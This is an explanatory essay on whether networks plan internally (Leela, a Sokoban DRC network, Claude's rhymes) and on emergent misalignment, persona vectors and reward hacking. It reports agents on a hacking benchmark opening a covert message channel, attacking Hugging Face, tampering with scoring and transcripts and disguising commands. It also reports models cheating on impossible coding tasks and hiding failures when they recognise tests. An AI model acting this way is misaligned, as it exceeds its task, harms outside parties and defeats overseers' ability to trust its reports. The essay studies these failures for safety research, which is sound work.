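They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to the position, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, since simple rules of thumb would probably miss them.

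Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than this one, the changed square and the square of the first move, copying the activations for the most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

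They also found some of the connections involved. Transformers move information through components called attention heads. One head in Leela often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. When the researchers blocked this single connection, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as h4 and the squares a rook could reach from it. Blocking these heads from using the square of the future move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

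Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations. It was 92% accurate at predicting where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% for one trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions that Leela gets right. They don't establish search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead depends a lot on the position.

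Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead breaks down on them or works normally and is then overruled. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that "learned priors override look-ahead". Retargeting could therefore fail even if engineers found the look-ahead and changed its goal, because another part of the network could still choose the move. None of Jenner and colleagues' experiments changed Leela's goal, so they don't show whether it could plan for anything except winning.

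### How a Sokoban network represents a plan

The most detailed evidence comes from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 board.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network for such tasks. They gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, only rewards and penalties. It runs its three layers three times before every move, using the same weights each time, and keeps a memory between moves. Reusing the weights makes repeated computation easier than it is for a transformer, whose layers don't share weights.

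DRC solves more levels if it has time to compute before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that it also gains this time by walking in circles, usually near the start of a level. Its plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments without circling. Giving it six steps of computation before its first move eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles.

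Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the plans. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked or sent a box to a different target. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time around when these plans became readable.

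A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe that seems to find "king safety" in a chess network but may only be detecting how many pieces are left. In a similar case, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier Sokoban probes had partly relied on channels that correlated with the plan but weren't part of it. The plan was simpler to read than those probes had suggested.

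It is in what they call path channels, which work like transparent maps laid over the board, with at least one for each direction. A high value on a square of a "right" map means a box on that square will get pushed to the right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, the "down" map is high on the first two squares of the route and the "right" map is high on the next two.

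Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by about 10%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term maps for moves up to about ten ahead and long-term maps for later moves, up to about 50 ahead. It keeps the second box's move on a long-term map until the first box has passed, then copies it to a short-term map.

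### How the plan grows

The 2025 paper also traced how the network builds its plans. The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Extending a path in a straight line has a stronger effect than turning, so paths go straight until something stops them. Walls produce negative values, which stop a path and spread back along it, erasing the part that led to the wall. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

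In one 20×20 level, a path growing back from a target went straight through a junction, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back to the junction and weakened the failed path until the other branch replaced it and connected with the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network stopped backtracking and planned a route through that wall.

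Understanding these weights also made it possible to improve the network. It had trained only on 10×10 boards (including the outer walls), and on much larger ones its plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each extension passes on 85% of the activation. After 15 squares the remaining signal is

$$0.85^{15} \approx 0.09.$$

If the weights are 1.2 times as large, each extension passes on $1.2 \times 0.85 = 1.02$ times the activation, so the path no longer fades. Taufeeque and colleagues increased the relevant weights by this factor, and the network could then solve a 40×40 level. With larger increases, it sometimes got stuck on wrong paths that it couldn't erase.

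Researchers have disagreed about whether this is search. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. It had found no representation of how good each plan was, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones where A* explores more positions. The 2025 paper then found competing paths that are active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them. This seems enough to count as search, although the network grows and prunes pieces of routes and never scores a list of complete plans.

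The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. But that learned measure differs slightly from the training reward. The network loses 0.1 points for each step, so it should prefer shorter routes. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. It seems to prefer whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest.

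The network's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which paths grow, not from a stored goal that engineers could overwrite to retarget the search. To make the network prefer another kind of route, such as one that avoids the middle of the board, they would have to change how it plans.

The results are more encouraging about whether training can find a search at all. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of path maps, extension weights and competition between directions. In the main network, the competition mechanism was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, and the extension weights emerged in a separate phase. So training didn't have to find the whole search at once, which was the worry of the reader who estimated how long it would take to find a solution with 1,000 parts. But DRC has only about 1.3 million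 weights, and its design suits the game unusually well. It repeatedly applies the same small set of weights to every square, which is what extending a path across a board requires.

### Changing the plan and changing the goal

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's memory to make it take the long one. The edits marked the squares on the short route as ones the player would never step onto or never push a box off, and marked the first square of the long route with the right direction. The network had to work out the rest of the long route itself.

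The player took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer was edited. Equivalent edits to a box's route worked in 56–81% of cases. Random edits of about the same size worked in 28–34% of cases for the player and 4–32% for boxes. The network therefore stayed competent after its plan was changed, but its goal was still to get the boxes onto the targets.

The 2024 paper tested edits on much harder levels and included one that comes closer to a change of goal. If $p$ is the direction a probe reads and $h$ the activations, the edited activations are

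$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

This makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's reading to at least a chosen level $\alpha$. The researchers edited the direction of a box's next push, which box the player would push next, and which target would be filled next. The table gives their results and the 2025 paper's results for editing channels directly. The last column counts an edit as a success if it could produce at least one of the possible alternatives.

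| What the researchers edited | Success on average | Success with any alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move | not measured | 99–99.7% |
| Channels that hold the boxes' routes | not measured | 86% |
| Direction of a box's next push (probe) | 49% | 83% |
| Which box comes next (probe) | 6% | 15% |
| Which target comes next (probe) | 5% | 13% |

Edits to the next move nearly always worked, but edits to the next target hardly ever did. The reason may be that the network builds paths from all the targets at once, and a box goes to whichever target its path connects with. This would mean that the network doesn't choose a target before planning a route. The "next target" that the probe reads would be a result of the plan, so overwriting it wouldn't change how the network plans.

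Successful edits to the plan didn't last, either. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network onto a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually found a better one and followed it. This may be because they edited only one square and left the rest of the old plan in place. But a competent planner should also recover from such interference if its goal stays the same, so engineers who changed only an AI's current plan would have to keep changing it.

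Part of the network's goal is clearly an input. The network gets the positions of the targets from the picture of the board, and it can solve levels with arrangements it has never seen, so moving a target makes it competently push a box to the new position. The rest of the goal, that boxes belong on targets, seems to be built into the weights that start paths at targets and connect them to boxes. Someone who wanted the boxes in the corners might be able to get them there by making the network represent targets in the corners. It is much harder to see what they would overwrite to make the player keep the boxes as far apart as possible.

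Eight of the network's channels mainly represent where the targets are, so an obvious experiment would be to overwrite those. To tell whether the network then pursued the new destination competently, researchers would need to know how often a box ends up there without any edit, $s_0$, with the edit, $s_e$, and after they move the real target there, $s_m$. The fraction

$$\frac{s_e - s_0}{s_m - s_0}$$

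would be 0 if the edit did nothing and 1 if it worked as well as moving the target. With invented rates of 5%, 35% and 80%, it would be 0.4, which is more than a nudge but well short of full competence. Even a score of 1 would leave the problem from the maze experiment, because the network might be pursuing its old goal on a board it now misperceives.

It isn't clear how far these results extend beyond Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether a general agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

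### Planning ahead inside language models

Language models are the systems that people would most want to retarget, but there is less evidence about how they plan. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote any of the second line, and the line normally ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green".

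This is clear evidence of look-ahead, and the two candidate words might be a sign of search. The planned word also works as a small goal that researchers can replace, which most of the game experiments lack, and the model then writes a sensible line that leads up to the new word. But the goal is only one word, and the model stops using it at the end of the line. The result supports the view that a mind's short-term goals can be replaced, which the sceptic in the discussion of Wentworth's 2025 update had already accepted, but it doesn't address the sceptic's doubts about long-term goals.

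Taufeeque and colleagues say that explanations like the one for rhymes hold only for the prompts researchers studied, while their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any level. To know that a language model plans in general, researchers would have to find the same process in many different tasks.

In a more complete example, Brinkmann and colleagues worked out how a small transformer finds paths through branching diagrams. The input specifies the point to reach, so the goal is separable by design. This shows that a transformer can learn a procedure that takes a goal as an input, despite its fixed number of layers. But the researchers trained it only on this task, which Jenner and colleagues describe as much simpler than chess.

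Telling planning from a collection of heuristics is harder in a large model. A network might appear to plan when it has only memorized that certain openings suit certain endings. *Searching for Search* points out that experiments often test something narrower than the question that prompted them. A probe may miss candidate plans because they are in a form it can't read, or it may detect something that only correlates with them. Editing a network is also difficult because concepts depend on one another. For example, nobody knows how to make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without damaging the rest of its arithmetic.

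The chess experiments suggest a way to make the test harder to pass by accident. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to a position that a strong network responds to and a weak one misses, because those changes matter only several moves later. For language models, an equivalent would be two nearly identical tasks that need different first steps because of something near the end, such as two recipes that differ only in whether the last step needs a hot oven. A model that planned would preheat the oven for the recipe that needed it, even in combinations it was unlikely to have seen, while a model that relied on familiar openings would start both recipes the same way.

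These questions are also separate from whether edits can change a model's character traits, such as how much it flatters people. An edit could make every answer more flattering even if the model planned none of them.

### Planning in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gets around the transformer's limit on sequential steps. A model can propose a plan, notice a problem with it, and try another. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and learned to correct itself partway through. When a model compares several written plans and picks one, it is searching even in the narrow sense that Jenner and colleagues use, and anyone can read the plans it considered.

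This kind of search also works for new goals. A model asked to plan a trip to Seattle and then a wedding will usually do a reasonable job of both. The prompt sets the goal, so nobody has to edit the model's activations. This is very close to what Wentworth meant by general-purpose search when he described Benito and his one-off errands. Behaviour alone provides stronger evidence of competence under a new goal for language models that reason in writing than for any of the game-playing networks.

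However, the goal in the prompt isn't necessarily the one Wentworth wants to replace. Benito works on whatever errand his employer gives him, but for his own reasons, such as his salary. Similarly, a model works on a user's task because training has made it respond to prompts that way. In the terms of Wentworth's exchange with Shah, the prompt sets the goal of a call that another part of the system makes. If training has produced a model that pursues high ratings, it will plan a trip to Seattle when that earns a high rating, and it may plan something else when that would earn a higher one. Changing "Seattle" to "Portland" in the prompt leaves the pursuit of ratings in place. Retargeting would have to change whatever makes the model take up the user's goal.

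Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's AI agents internally optimize for a goal. If they don't, there may be no outermost goal to find, much as the sceptic argued about human minds. Engineers could then set almost any short-term goal through the prompt, but there would be no single part of the agent they could change to set a long-term one.

A prompt also has to name the goal in words. Someone could write "do what people really value" at the top of every prompt, but the model would act on its own interpretation of the phrase, which might be closer to what people say they value. Retargeting is supposed to avoid this by connecting the search directly to a concept that engineers have examined. But if interpretability tools could identify that concept, engineers might be able to insert it in place of the words and let the model reason towards it in writing. They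 would then need to understand the concept but not the search. This weaker form of retargeting would still depend on the model pursuing the goals it is given.

It would also depend on how much of the planning happens in the text. Leela can look several moves ahead in a single pass without writing anything, so a language model might settle on an answer internally and then write out reasons that had little to do with it. Researchers can check this by editing the text. Suppose a model has written half of a plan for getting to Seattle by Friday, and they change the destination to Portland in both the prompt and the reasoning so far. If the planning happens in the text, the remaining steps should lead to Portland and be about as good as if Portland had been the destination from the start. If the model keeps returning to Seattle, as the Sokoban network returned to its own plan when the edits stopped,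 then part of the goal is stored outside the text.

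## What fine-tuned language models show about learned values

If a language model has a long-term goal that its prompt didn't set, training must have put it there. Alignment by default requires that goal to be a concept of human values that the model learned in pretraining. Wentworth expected the goal to be a concept of the rating process instead. A model could also finish training with neither goal, only habits that earned good ratings. Researchers found some of the most useful evidence by accident, when they trained a model to do one bad thing and it started doing many others.

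### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that it wanted to kill people or take over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

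Two comparisons suggested that the model had learned something about the assistant's intentions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but requested as teaching material. In the second case the model still learned to write insecure code, but for an honest reason.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same areas did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice started its list with robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training,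 so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it gives the model much less detail about how a bad assistant behaves than a written answer does. They took this result as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Kosoy described this mechanism, in which a little feedback is enough if pretraining has already built the concept. Training selected a bad concept here, but alignment by default relies on the same mechanism.

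### Directions for character traits

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, added each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. They named the strongest the toxic persona feature because it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

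In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report finding similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. It could also bring a misaligned model's rate of such answers nearly back to its original level. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

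Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) starts from a chosen trait instead of a misbehaving model. Researchers have a model answer the same questions twice, once with an instruction to act evil and once with an instruction to act harmlessly. Another model checks that each answer shows the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

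Steering with $v$ makes the model act more evil. Similar vectors exist for other traits, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these vectors form by extracting them from 17 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. The effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened mainly during preference training, when developers train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. So pretraining formed the vectors and preference training changed how strongly the model expressed them, which is the order alignment by default requires.

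### Why the lesson might be broad

The description lengths from the worked example about ratings give one explanation for emergent misalignment. Suppose "act maliciously" takes 15 bits to point to, and "act maliciously, but only when writing code" takes 25. If all the training examples are code, both rules predict the same answers, so the broad rule remains favored by 10 bits however many examples there are.

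Examples of good behaviour outside programming would be evidence against the broad rule but not the narrow one. Wang and colleagues' results from retraining a misaligned GPT-4o fit this fairly well. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to almost zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving only 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the model retrained on it was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that the health advice weakened the broad rule more than the narrow one.

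The speed of this recovery may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths evened out, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results also fit poorly with the simple explanation, which predicts that a model should learn the broad rule first. They found that models that became misaligned had, on average, already gained 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by the last saved copy without significant misalignment. In one run, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 training steps but was not yet significantly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the misalignment by stopping training early.

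But a model may change internally before its answers do. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. If developers stop training early, a model might similarly have moved along the broad direction, but not far enough for tests to detect it.

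### How well the results replicate

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models. Because any fine-tuning can degrade behaviour a little, they defined emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. They measured it by having the models complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

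Only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more susceptible overall, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, found no clear relationship with size. The choice of data probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues mention work on other datasets in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

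*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also argues against relying on a single misalignment rate. Two models with the same rate can behave quite differently, and a model with a low rate can still show a large change in one kind of behaviour. Deception was among the behaviours that increased most consistently.

A more serious problem for the intentions account is that the teaching-material comparison doesn't always hold. That comparison was the best evidence that models respond to why the assistant writes bad code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a separate study of open-weight models found significant misalignment even when the insecure code was for teaching. The paper's own measurements couldn't establish which of the two versions was worse.

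In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Rewriting the training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half even though the content was the same. Models that had only been instructed to act evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and evilness.

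Nor did different kinds of training push a model in the same direction. In one OLMo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing a direction from the medically trained model gave these results:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
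| The one from insecure code | 15.3% |

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that what a model has learned before fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked even with activations from the pretrained model, before it had been trained as an assistant.

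These experiments suggest that a model has several directions for bad behaviour, and that training moves it along whichever ones fit the data. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, since a different feature could produce those errors. Li and colleagues' evidence counts against a single direction that controls all good and bad behaviour, but not against the existence of simple directions.

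### Why a direction for evil isn't a direction for human values

If training can easily select "villain", perhaps it can also select "good person". But training a model not to be a villain determines very little about what it values. Such a model could still favor either keeping a town's old oak or widening the road. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines an evil model as one that acts out of malice and takes pleasure in human pain. Developers could train a model to be nothing like that, and it could still be eager to flatter everyone it talks to.

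The directions may also represent a stereotype. If a model learns what evil means from fiction, its idea of the opposite could be the way admirable characters talk. Leong worried about concepts like this, which are based on what people say about values. It would pass most researchers' tests, in which another language model usually reads the answers and scores how evil they are. That model would give equally good scores to a model that cares about people and to one that plays a caring character whenever someone asks a moral question.

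Steering is a lenient test in another way. The earliest persona vectors from OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. A vector at that angle has

$$0.3^2 = 9\%$$

of its squared length along the later direction, yet it still changed the finished model's behaviour in the intended way. Quite different directions can therefore make a model nicer or nastier. A successful steering experiment doesn't show which of them, if any, is accurate enough for a powerful planner to use as its goal.

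### Flattery and passing tests

Sycophancy would be an obvious symptom if ratings taught models to pursue approval, but a model can also flatter people without having approval as a goal. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that OLMo-3 had a sycophancy direction long before anyone had rated its answers, and that training on preferred answers weakened the direction's effect. A model can learn flattery from human writing, where it is common. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) finds that ready-made persona vectors work about as well as steering methods designed specifically for sycophancy, which suggests that sycophancy may be part of a broader character.

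Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, is better evidence that models learn a proxy. A commenter on *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* gave an example from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.5. The model cheated 35% of the time when given impossible programming tasks, even though the prompt told it not to write code just for the tests and asked it to say if a task was unreasonable. The model had been told what the user wanted, and it could have complied by saying that the task was impossible. But a model trying only to pass the tests would presumably have cheated far more often, so neither passing the tests nor doing what the user wanted explains the result as the model's only goal.

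A model can learn to cheat without becoming openly malicious. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This result is closer to Wentworth's prediction than emergent misalignment is, because a system that seeks high ratings has a reason to deceive whoever gives them but no reason to sound malicious.

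### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a secret string, or flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't let anyone in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

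OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they had little need to steal answers.

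The agents didn't use those flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't captured through the intended weakness. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so submitting the flags would have worked. Instead of submitting them, the agents tried to replace the target programs with ones they could break into, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained commands that the agents had successfully disguised as other commands, all on a small scale.

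Hundreds of agents therefore worked hard to satisfy a check that they believed was part of the scoring but that probably didn't exist. They also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. Their behavior looks a lot like that of the AI in Wentworth's dialogue with Tyre, which acts on its concept of the rating process and is willing to change whatever the raters will see.

Some agents, however, ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it had already given up on that score. Some of them probably had, because they had seen their flag too early and believed the scorer would disqualify them. That would explain why they were willing to take the risk, but not why they helped the others.

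### What an incident can show about goals

An incident proves that a system can behave in a certain way, but it says much less about how often the system would. Suppose each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 86\%.$$

We can therefore infer little about a typical agent from the existence of the board. The attack is better evidence, because 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board joined it. Even those agents weren't typical, because most had probably been given an impossible task and started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. They may also have influenced one another. One agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, according to a passage from the report that a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent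 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

Researchers also can't tell from an incident how lasting the goal was. The agents were instructed to capture a flag, so they might have pursued the score only because they took it to be the point of the task. In that case, the goal came from the prompt and would end with the task. Training might instead have given the models a lasting tendency to satisfy scorers, or taught them to keep trying whatever happens. One of the models in the experiment, unreleased at the time, was known inside OpenAI for its persistence.

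Varying an impossible task could help to separate these explanations:

| Version of the task | Pursues what the user wants | Pursues the score | Habit of never giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks to hear if it's impossible, but only a flag scores | Reports the problem | Cheats | Cheats |
| A correct report of the problem gets full marks | Reports the problem | Reports the problem | Often still cheats |
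| Nobody scores the task, and the agent knows this | Reports the problem | Has no reason to cheat | Keeps trying |

The test of Opus 4.5 resembles the first version. The other two versions would show whether the remaining cheating came from a goal or a habit.

Researchers would then have to find out where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for such investigations after the attack. METR wanted to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes, and because the transcripts were so long, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

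### Fixing failures by trial

Alignment by default relies on developers trying again when training goes wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents as the developers.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to cure small language models of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks for that failure. If a model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, then the method has closed

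$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gaps would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average is 40%.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark, which was hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, which simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods reduced almost every failure there too and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, an AI researcher used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on these failures. A small amount of data can improve a model's behaviour substantially if the model already has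 a concept of the behaviour that developers want.

The choice of benchmarks made a big difference. When the agents optimized for only one, the improvement didn't generalize. This fits the worked example about ratings. Exploiting scorers requires a description of each one, while "don't deceive people" stays the same length however many scorers there are. Using several scorers with different flaws should therefore make the intended behaviour the simplest explanation in a wider range of conditions, though it wouldn't help with a flaw they all share.

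Choosing the best of many attempts also makes the chosen method look better than it is. Suppose 150 methods, about as many as the agents tried for each failure, are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. The results on the unseen benchmark and in the simulated conversations make it unlikely that luck explains all of the improvement.

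The agents in charge of removing reward hacking from small models sometimes engaged in reward hacking themselves. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs (about 38) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, built training data that imitated the benchmark, or concealed a step that broke the rules.

### Failures that tests would miss

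All ten failures already had public benchmarks. Wentworth argued in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that developers will fix this kind of problem anyway, and that the danger comes from problems that trial and error doesn't catch. He was also doubtful about handing the difficult problems to AIs. He compared the people doing so to the client in a comedy sketch who demands seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. A better expert can't help a client who doesn't understand what to ask for. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing problems for which people already know what to measure, and they limit their claims to those problems.

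A model might also recognize when someone is testing it. Suppose it misbehaves in 20% of ordinary cases but only 1% of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, developers will measure a failure rate of

$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

They might try several training methods, choose the one with this result, and believe they had nearly solved the problem. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues' unseen benchmark protects against a model that has adapted to particular tests, but less well against one that can recognize tests in general. Their main target models, with 2 to 7 billion weights, are probably less able to recognize tests than the systems people worry about.

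The July agents thought about their evaluation constantly, but this didn't make them behave better. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they tried to change the transcripts. They also kept reasoning openly about what they were doing, which let investigators reconstruct much of it. Awareness of a test can therefore hide a failure, either because the model behaves well only while it expects a check or because it tampers with the evidence. Realistic tests help with the first problem, and records that the model can't edit help with the second.

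Training can also hide a failure without the model intending it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that three standard remedies for emergent misalignment left some of it in place, but only in response to certain prompts, some of them harmless. The remedies reduced misalignment on those prompts too, but a developer who didn't test any of them would have concluded that it was gone.

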